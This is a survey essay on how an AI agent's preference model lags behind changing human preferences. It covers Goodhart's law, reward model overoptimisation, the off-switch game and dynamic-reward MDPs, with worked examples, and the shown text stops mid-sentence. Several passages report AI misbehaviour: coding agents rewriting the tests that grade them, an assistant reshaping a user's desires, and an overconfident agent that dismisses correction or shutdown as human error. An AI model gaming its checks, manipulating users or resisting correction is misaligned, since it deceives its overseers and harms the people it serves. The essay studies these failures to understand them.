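# How an AI agent's target falls behind people's changing preferences

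## Stated preferences, learned models and Goodhart's law

An AI agent that acts for a person relies on a model of what that person wants. If the person's wants change and the model doesn't, the agent can competently keep doing something its user no longer wants. Illingworth (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, describes an everyday case in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*. Illingworth had told an AI scraper (a tool that collects new publications) to bring back only peer-reviewed work. Then much of the most useful material on AI and education began to come out as preprints and as white papers from AI companies. The instruction stayed near the top of the tool's memory file, and for months the tool filtered that material out without showing an error message. Colleagues kept emailing papers that the scraper should have caught first, and eventually Illingworth read the file.

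Two separate problems can make an agent's target differ from what a person wants. First, any recorded instruction or score is a proxy objective, a measurable target that the agent optimises in place of what the person wants, and hard optimisation tends to make the two diverge. Second, the person's preferences can change after they are recorded.

### Stated, revealed and current preferences

Economists distinguish a stated preference, which is what a person says they want at a given time, from a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what the person does. The two often differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which borrows the distinction to study language models, gives the usual explanation that statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while people make choices under constraints and trade-offs.

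Stated preferences also leave things out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. To compare stated preferences with observed choices, they had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, received a person's choices, and another received the written instructions. Each then predicted that person's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices got 74% right and the copy with the instructions got 71%. With as few as two observed choices, the model predicted as well as it did with the instructions.

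Three percentage points is not much. The share of choices that both copies got wrong is more useful, and it was over a quarter. The session took 27 minutes on average, hardly long enough for anyone's taste in gambles to change. Some of the errors probably came from people choosing inconsistently, but a model of someone's preferences can clearly be inaccurate before those preferences have had time to change.

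Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similarly loose link between what people say they value in AI assistants and how they rate the answers. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers, including factuality and creativity, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a text measure built to capture it. This is a problem for an agent, which has to turn a word like "factual" into something it can compute. Concrete requests were more informative. When someone had complained in written feedback that answers ran too long, even in a previous conversation, length did less to raise that person's ratings.

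An agent needs to know what a person wants at the time it acts. The person's statements and past choices are evidence of this, but they date from earlier. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that because preferences change and depend on context, they cannot be the target for AI systems with a broad remit. Even if preferences are this variable, an assistant ordering dinner arguably still needs some account of what its user likes to eat.

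### How an agent comes to have a preference model

A preference model is whatever an agent uses to predict what a person wants, such as a trained function or a page of notes.

The trained function is usually a reward model, which scores outputs by predicting how strongly people will prefer them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Most of the data are pairwise comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early example of the method, people watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and said which they preferred. For a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same prompt.

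The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. It gives every output a number r and says that the probability of a person preferring output a to output b is

P(a over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, the probability that a is preferred is 50%. If a is one point ahead, it is about 73%, and at two points about 88%. The 2017 paper compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely, or equivalently minimising the sum of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Adding ten points to every score changes no probability, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. For this reason,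 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute amount of value.

Training then pushes the language model towards high scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective for a prompt x and an answer y:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it began, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A low β lets training move the model further to raise its score.

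These formulas don't include time. The function r takes a prompt and an answer but no date, and the plain Bradley-Terry fit gives a comparison from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. Unless developers collect new comparisons and train again, the target will continue to reflect the old ones.

Chatbots that remember their users have a simpler method, which is to keep notes about each person and give them to the language model along with each new message. The model uses both to answer. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a help page for ChatGPT, distinguishes details that users explicitly ask the chatbot to remember, such as a dietary preference, from information it picks up in past chats. A passing remark about liking Thai food may affect a later suggestion for lunch. A note can be based on little evidence. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of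 you* (2025), the reporter had once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and from then on ChatGPT remembered a dislike of lentils.

Saved notes about a user also tend to become wrong or irrelevant over time, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming*, its announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT. The new system revises notes in the background, so a note that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. This is easier than updating a preference, because the trip has an end date, whereas a user who stops being vegetarian may never mention it.

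### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when policymakers rely on it to steer the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop tracking what it measured. In AI training the measure is the proxy reward, and Wang and colleagues define the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus that reward. Overoptimisation occurs when training moves a model towards outputs that raise the proxy reward but lower the true objective.

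In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimizing a metric can fail to serve the goal it stands in for. They write G for the true goal and M for the metric.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone, as when M = G + noise. Selecting for high M then selects partly for high G and partly for high noise, so G will tend to be lower than M. If G and the noise are independent and both follow the same normal distribution around zero, a candidate with an M of 4 has an expected G of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four types, since in this simple model a higher M still means a higher G on average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it is also unavoidable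 with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart is worse because the relationship between the metric and the goal changes at extreme values. Wind speed, for example, varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who learned the rule from low masts and used it to pick the windiest altitude would be relying on it where it no longer holds. Formally, the goal G and the metric M are related by G = M + x up to some threshold and G = M + y beyond it, and no amount of data from below the threshold gives the value of y. Strongly optimising a language model creates the same kind of problem when the model produces answers unlike any that people compared.

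In causal Goodhart, a metric and a goal are correlated, but the agent's action bypasses the cause of that correlation and so raises the metric without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training against that reward model then yields longer answers that are no better. Correlations that could lead to this mistake are easy to find in real ratings. In the data of Chen and colleagues, features that the survey never asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the text measures of the qualities people said they cared about.

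Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. In AI training, the other party can be the model being trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside in 2022 on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. That reason no longer holds. Wang and colleagues list rewriting the tests that grade a model's work as a typical pattern in AI coding agents.

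### Three sources of the gap

Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal as G(s), a function only of the state of the world. All four variants of Goodhart's law can therefore occur even when a person's preferences never change. Preference drift, which is change over time in what a person or population prefers, changes G itself. A model that was perfect when it was built then develops a lag, a distance between the preferences it represents and the current ones, even without optimisation pressure. Illingworth's scraper followed its instruction exactly, without exploiting a loophole.

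The agent may also have caused the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food, and it is unclear which request the assistant should follow. In a second version, the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but sincerely content. Carroll and colleagues show that common training objectives can reward this kind of influence.

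Alice's case resembles causal Goodhart in that an intervention upsets a relationship, but her assistant also changes what she wants. In causal Goodhart, the goal stays fixed. Building enough windmills in one place slows the wind and spoils the forecast that justified them, but their owner still wants electricity as much as before. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that wins their compliance by shaping their desires. Performativity is the general name for a system altering the data it learns from. Maier, Maier and David (2025) acknowledge performativity in *Take Goodhart Seriously* but keep a static framework because they consider the results on performativity too preliminary for their argument.

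A little bookkeeping keeps the sources apart. Let M be the value that the agent's model gives to some option, G₀ the value the person put on it when the model's data came in, and Gₜ the value they put on it now. Let Hₜ be the value they would put on it now if the agent had never influenced them. Then

M − Gₜ = (M − G₀) + (G₀ − Hₜ) + (Hₜ − Gₜ).

On the right, the first bracket is the initial error, the second is change that would have happened anyway and that the model has missed, and the third is change the agent caused. Although this is only an identity, it shows that the brackets can cancel, which is easy to overlook. If the model is wrong about someone's preferences and the agent gradually shifts those preferences to match the model, the total gap shrinks to zero. Alice's contentment at the end is therefore not evidence that the assistant served her well.

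The three sources require different evidence. To find error at the start, researchers have to compare the model with what people wanted when the data were collected. To find drift, they have to question the same people again later and distinguish real change from response instability, which is people's tendency to give different answers to the same question at different times, sometimes only because of noise. Influence is the hardest to establish because nobody observes Hₜ, so researchers need comparable people who did not use the agent. Better data help with initial error and updating helps with drift, but an agent that updates on preferences it has produced only confirms them. Researchers therefore need to distinguish among the three sources before treating evidence that agents serve people worse over time as support for any one of them.

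Cases do not always sort cleanly, even one as small as Illingworth's. The rule went out of date when the field changed, but the wish behind it, to see the best new work, may have stayed the same. Illingworth also recalls writing the rule in a mood in which self-restriction "felt like rigour", so it may have been a poor proxy from the start.

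## Mathematical models of lag and overoptimisation

Drift and proxy error usually occur together, so a case like Illingworth's doesn't show how much harm each one does. A mathematical model can leave one of them out. In the simplest model of drift, an agent measures the right thing without error and still falls behind.

### Averaging over a moving preference

Suppose a person's taste for spicy food is a number that rises by v between one meal and the next. After each meal the agent records the number correctly, and it estimates the current taste by averaging its last n records with equal weight. The newest record is right, the one before it is v too low, and the oldest is (n − 1)v too low. The lag is the average of these shortfalls:

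lag = v × (0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) / n = v(n − 1)/2.

An average of 11 records lags the person's taste by five meals' worth of change, and an average of 101 records lags it by fifty. If the agent never discards a record, the number of records n goes up with every meal, so the lag grows without limit and the estimate changes half as fast as the person's taste.

A sudden change has a similar effect. If someone eats vegetarian dinners for 300 evenings and then goes back to meat, an agent that counts all dinners equally needs another 300 dinners with meat before meat makes up half of its record. The longer the old habit lasted, the longer the agent takes to catch up. Giving old records less weight limits the lag but makes the estimate noisier.

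More data also makes the agent more confident. Suppose each record includes random noise with standard deviation s. A Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over the possible values of the preference and updates it after each observation. If it assumes that the preference never changes, knows s and starts with no firm view, then after n observations its distribution is a bell curve centred on their average, with standard deviation s/√n. With s = 1 and v = 0.01, the expected lag and the learner's uncertainty compare as follows.

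| Observations | Lag | Learner's standard deviation | Lag in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 4.995 | 0.032 | 158 |

For the first 34 observations, the lag is smaller than the standard deviation, and treating the preference as fixed is a reasonable approximation. After 1,000 observations, the learner assigns almost no probability to the person's real preference.

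s/√n depends only on the number of observations, so nothing the person does can increase the learner's uncertainty. A learner that estimated the noise from its data would do somewhat better, because the records would scatter more widely as the preference moved. But if it still assumed a fixed preference, it would treat the scatter as inconsistency in the person. After 1,000 observations in this example, its error would still be about 50 times the standard deviation it calculated for its estimate.

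### Confidence and correction

An agent's confidence affects whether it has a reason to let people correct it. Researchers usually model this question as an assistance game, in which an agent helps a person while learning what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game between a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward. That reward depends on parameters, written θ, that only the human knows. The robot watches the human's actions and forms a belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in at least one optimal pair of strategies, the robot's actions depend only on that belief and the current state of the world.

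The definition describes θ as "static reward parameters", and the game draws them once, at the start, so the age of evidence about θ makes no difference. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number of possible reward parameters to about 10^400, compared with around ten in a few earlier studies. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still draws the human's objective from a distribution at the beginning. The formalism could accommodate change if θ described how a taste develops over time, but the designer would then have to anticipate the ways it could develop.

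*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a one-round game to model when a robot would allow a person to switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human but is unsure what U is. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action only if U is at least zero, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise.

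Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance to U = 10 and a 30% chance to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the human blocks the action when U is negative, so the robot has an incentive of 3 to wait. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. The incentive then drops to 0.1, and it reaches zero when the robot is certain.

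Real people sometimes press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also considered a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

incentive to wait = σ² × (human's responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot).

Responsiveness here is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. As σ shrinks toward zero, the first term also approaches zero, but the second does not. If μ is 1 and the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U)), the robot waits only if σ is above about 1.4. Below that, the expected loss from the human's mistakes exceeds the expected benefit of the human's knowledge, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

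People would sometimes want an agent to resist being switched off. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent with an out-of-date model may treat an adult who has changed their mind in the same way. Years of records favour the action, so the agent is almost certain that it is good and attributes the objection to human error. In the averaging example, σ falls as 1/√n while the lag grows, so the agent has less reason to accept correction as its estimate becomes more wrong.

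This link between drift and deference is an inference, because the off-switch game lasts one round and the paper leaves repeated interaction and mistaken models to future work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. The robot still chooses based on its own belief, even if that belief is outdated.

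An agent that doubts everything is of little use, so making agents permanently unsure would not solve the problem. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian calculation. But if preferences drift, the correct calculation gives more uncertainty than s/√n, because the person may have changed since the last observation. A designer who modelled the drift would get some of the extra caution without adding it artificially.

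### Optimising an incomplete proxy

In the opposite case, the person's preferences stay the same but the agent's target leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes. The person's utility U increases with each attribute, but a resource constraint prevents the agent from raising them all indefinitely. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The agent receives a proxy objective that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and it gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

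If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound (their Theorem 1). To see why, suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum in the final state. The agent could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

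This need not hurt the person, who may not mind the lower bounds much. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. One is compactness, which in this setting means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If compactness holds at every level of utility, and a missing attribute can fall low enough, then optimising the proxy eventually takes utility below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the agent uses. The theorem also shows that if compactness fails, an agent can fully optimise some proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

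Compactness is easier to recognise through what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity. The sensitivity of an attribute is the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it uses up:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the amount of the attribute and C is the resource cost. Sensitivity falls if people get less out of each further unit or if each further unit costs more. When it falls towards zero for every attribute, compactness follows, provided that utility and cost are both sums over the separate attributes and that cost never stops rising at some minimum rate.

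Their example is a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. The following illustration uses the same kind of constraint with numbers chosen to be easy to check. Call the attributes A, B, C and D, let none of them go below zero, and let

A² + B² + C² + D² = 100.

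The person's true value is A + B + C + D and the agent's proxy is A + B. The agent starts from A = B = 1 and C = D = 7, and keeps A equal to B and C equal to D throughout. The last column of the table gives the true value after the person comes to care twice as much about C and D.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | Value at original weights | Value with C and D doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 30 |
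| (3.16, 3.16, 6.32, 6.32) | 6.3 | 19.0 | 31.6 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the original weights, the agent helps at first. A and B start out seven times as sensitive as C and D, so moving resources to them raises the true value. Beyond (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal, the proxy keeps rising but the true value falls. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the true value is back to 16. The final 1% gain in the proxy then lowers it by nearly two units. It stops falling at 14.1 only because C and D can't go below zero.

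After the preference changes, the best stopping point moves from A = B = 5 to A = B = √10, or about 3.16. An agent that still stops at 5 leaves the person with a value of 30, the same as in the starting state. Going any further makes the person worse off than if the agent had done nothing, whereas with the original weights that happened only beyond 7. The stopping points can be compared across the two value columns, but the totals can't because the weights differ. The proxy column is the same in both cases, so a developer who monitored only the proxy would see no sign of the change.

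Drift can also help the person. If they had instead come to value A and B twice as much, the best stopping point would have risen to 6.32, and even complete optimisation of the proxy would have left them better off, at 28.3 compared with 18 at the start. Drift makes the harm start earlier only when the person's preferences shift towards something the proxy omits.

Sensitivities can also change while preferences stay the same. A reader whose feed has lost its variety may start asking for variety because there is so little left. In the model, this reader has the same utility function but is in a different state. An agent should respond to the request whether or not the reader's preferences have changed, but if it records the request as a new lasting preference, it will oversupply variety later.

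In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm. It is too weak, because a lower bound can stop the damage before the person ends up worse off than they started. In Neth's example, which has two attributes and a budget of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, an agent that starts from (2, 2) and maximises x alone increases the total from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out every utility function that has a lower limit, and optimising a proxy can do harm even with such a limit.

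Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this condition guarantees that optimising the proxy will eventually leave the person worse off than they are now. In the illustration, the starting state does not meet the condition at the original weights, because it is worth 16 and a state with no C can be worth as much as 17.3. Once the weight on C and D has doubled, the starting state is worth 30 and a state with no C is worth at most 24.5, so the condition is met. A change in preferences can therefore be enough to make eventual harm certain.

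### A complete proxy with outdated weights

Even an agent that knows everything a person cares about may have outdated estimates of how much each thing matters. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study what they call tradeoff proxies, which increase with every attribute the person values but trade them off at the wrong rates. They don't discuss changing preferences, but a preference model that was accurate when built and then went out of date would be a proxy of this kind.

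In the four-attribute illustration, outdated weights alone do little damage. If an agent maximises A + B + C + D for someone who now counts C and D double, it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), which is worth 30 to that person, about 5% less than the best possible 31.6. If the weight on C and D had risen steadily from 1 to 2 and the agent had averaged all its observations, its weight would be about 1.5 and the loss would be under 1%. The loss is 55% if the agent fully optimises only A + B.

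The small losses depend on the curved constraint, under which a modest change in weights moves the best state only a little. With a straight-line budget, the best state can shift abruptly. Suppose the agent divides ten units between A, worth 1.1 per unit, and C, worth 1, so it puts everything into A. If C's value rises to 2, the old allocation yields 11 when 20 is available, so the same doubling causes a 45% loss.

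Cross and colleagues identify how bad the worst case can be by considering the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the person values one of these states at η or less, then there is some tradeoff proxy that, when fully optimised, leaves the person with no more than η. In their example, a restaurant agent is trained to pursue both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that increases with both would still lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

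The theorem shows only that such proxies exist, which seriously limits its use in predicting what a real agent will do. The same limitation applies to the paper's result on proxies that agree closely with a person's values almost everywhere. However strict the test of agreement, some proxy passes it and still has its maximum at the worst possible state. The construction puts a thin spike at that state, and Cross and colleagues concede that training would not naturally produce one. Estimating the risk would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce and, for drift, how far and in which direction people's weights usually move.

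### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee that the human benefits, because before the first update the agent might destroy a large amount of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny increase in the proxy. By Proposition 3, the most the human can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the agent off immediately.

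They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. An efficient recommender might still reduce the diversity of its content, but only to increase revenue or engagement. Under Theorem 3, the human should build the proxy from the J attributes that are currently most sensitive and treat the others as staying at their present levels. Within some region around the current state, anything an efficient agent does to raise this proxy also raises the human's utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7) in the illustration, A and B each have a sensitivity of 1/2 and C and D each have a sensitivity of 1/14, so A + B is the right proxy. The guarantee ends at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are 1/10.

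The agent must also not leave the region before the next update. If it changes the world at a rate of at most ε and the human updates the proxy every δ units of time, it can move no further than εδ between updates. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement as long as a move of that length stays within the region, so an agent that works twice as fast needs updates twice as often. Proposition 5 guarantees that the process reaches the best possible state, but it requires the agent to leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. The human must also build each proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes, so that resources always move from where they matter least to where they matter most.

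All these results keep the human's utility function fixed, so the human replaces the proxy only because the world has changed. The theorems don't prove that regular updates would also solve the problem of changing preferences. The safe region depends on the order of the sensitivities, and a change of preference can reverse that order even if the agent does nothing. At (5, 5, 5, 5), doubling the weight on C and D raises their sensitivity to 1/5 and leaves A and B at 1/10, so the right proxy immediately switches to C + D. Updates would have to be frequent relative to how fast the person's preferences drift as well as how fast the agent acts, and each would have to reflect what the person wants at the time. Proposition 5 doesn't carry over directly either, because its proof relies on utility increasing towards a fixed maximum.

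Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the agent must not interfere with the human's ability to change the proxy, citing the off-switch game. An overconfident learner is poorly suited to meeting this requirement.

Neth raises the more basic objection that choosing the proxy by sensitivity requires the human to measure every attribute and know how much each one contributes to true utility. People use proxies because they can't do this. Neth suggests a less demanding rule, under which the human only has to notice whether things are getting better or worse. When they get worse, the human stops the agent, builds a better proxy and starts again. This doesn't guarantee that the human ends up better off than at the start, since things may get worse immediately. But the rule suits changing preferences, because a person's sense that things are getting worse reflects what they want at the time, so nobody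 has to model the drift. The rule would fail if the agent had influenced that sense.

### Predicting when optimisation turns harmful

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the point at which further optimisation stops helping. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models were trained on its choices. When a language model was optimised for a smaller model's score, the gold score first rose with the square root of the language model's divergence from its starting point, then fell as the divergence grew.

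The safe amount of divergence turns out to depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the gain from M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, and proved that it can be no more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the expected quality of the best of many random draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should be about log(pM). A lower limit wastes the data, and a higher one risks overoptimisation. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels,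 the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Returns to data are therefore very low. Multiplying the comparisons by 500 raised √(log M) by only 40%.

Both sets of experiments used a fixed model as the judge, so they measured overoptimisation without any drift. Drift would presumably lower the safe limit. If only one comparison in ten still reflected people's current preferences and the other nine were noise, log(pM) would fall by about 2.3, and so should K. Outdated comparisons may be worse than noise, since they all point towards the old preference. Wang and colleagues report that repeatedly retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains in each round.

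Depending on the conditions, true value can rise and then fall, improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, according to a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). Only differences between scores matter, so a proxy that overstates every answer equally does no harm, and a proxy needs no update if a person comes to like all the options slightly more by the same amount. Errors can also slow training without causing overoptimisation. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training can stall around a bad answer if its score is above the model's current average but below the best answer's score. An answer that people used to like could plausibly end up with such a score.

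Whether optimising a proxy harder improves the outcome depends largely on how often the proxy makes very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the goal-plus-error model from regressional Goodhart to study an agent that accepts only the options with the highest measured scores. If goal and error are independent and both follow bell curves, very large errors are extremely rare, and the measure stays informative even when selection is quite strict. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve, an option with an exceptional score probably got it from an exceptional error. If the error's tail is a power law heavier than the goal's, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top options, in which case stricter selection makes the outcome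 worse.

How hard an agent can safely select depends heavily on how the measure's errors are distributed. For a measure that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and bell-curve errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation implies that an agent could pick the top one in fifty billion options before the measure became uninformative. For the same correlation with heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against selecting fewer than the top 14%. If the heavy-tailed measure's correlation is 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. So if errors are heavy-tailed and drift lowered the correlation between a preference model and a person's preferences from 0.99 to 0.9, an agent that had been safely choosing from the top 14% of options would be selecting much too hard.

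The outcome of optimisation depends on how the error relates to the goal, as well as on how heavy the error's tail is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error and the goal are independent. When both followed bell curves and the goal varied more than the error, the goal kept rising under optimisation even though its correlation with the measure went to zero. They call this benign. They also constructed a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Optimisation then drove the goal to its minimum, and did so faster when the error's tail was lighter, the reverse of the usual pattern. Changing preferences could easily create this kind of dependence. If someone has turned against the things they used to like most, their old ratings overstate the value of the options they now like least.

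Keeping a model close to its starting point doesn't reliably help when rewards are heavy-tailed either. Majka and El-Mhamdi, summarising earlier work, write that in this case there is always some policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small divergence penalty and a low true reward.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how the danger varies with an agent's capability. The paper compares a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes with a highly capable agent that pursues an unrelated goal. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between the results of these two. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Random edits would probably do little damage, because even getting a change accepted takes skill. Under conditions the paper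 specifies, a capable enough agent with a fixed goal defined by outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results. This model also keeps the designer's preferences fixed.

None of this work lets a developer calculate in advance when a particular agent should stop optimising. The results on tails cover specific families of distributions, and a developer would have to know the true goal to tell which one applies. Maier and colleagues argue that because nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation on principle and leave a safety margin. If people's preferences change, the breaking point moves, and a margin that was adequate at release may become too small.

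The agent can also change people's preferences. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommender whose suggestions affect what its user likes, and found that optimising the measure could become harmful even in this basic setting. They criticise testing algorithms on fixed datasets, which can't reveal this feedback because the preferences were recorded before the algorithm had any effect.

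## Formal analysis of which preferences an agent should serve

If an agent can change what its user likes, its designer has to decide which version of the user should judge the results. The designer faces the same decision even when the agent has no influence, because people also change by themselves, and their earlier and later preferences can conflict. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem with their example of Alice and her fast food. They built a mathematical framework for the problem and used it to compare eight possible answers.

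### A reward function for each cognitive state

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent takes an action a, which moves the world from state s to state s′ with some probability. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon, the number of steps the agent takes into account.

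A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to a Markov decision process. θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. In an assistance game, θ stays fixed and the agent only has to discover it. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent already knows every reward function and how the person moves between them, so any remaining difficulty is about what the agent should aim for.

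Each reward function can evaluate any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, people can disapprove today of something they would enjoy in another state. The DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best according to every cognitive state θ the person could reach.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores each action as follows.

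| Bob's cognitive state | Agent does nothing | Agent shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Over ten steps, natural Bob scores a policy of doing nothing at 100 and a policy of always showing him conspiracy theories at −1,000. Bob the theorist scores doing nothing at −1,000 and always showing him conspiracy theories at 1,000. No policy is best for both, so the problem is ambiguous.

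The numbers give no reason to side with natural Bob, though most readers will. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has some energy she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Here the changed person is plausibly right. The two problems are mathematically identical, so any formula that chooses a policy from the scores and transitions alone must treat Bob and Diana the same, and it will be wrong about at least one of them if the right answers differ.

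### Serving the preferences a person started with

The closest match to an agent with an out-of-date preference model is the initial-reward objective:

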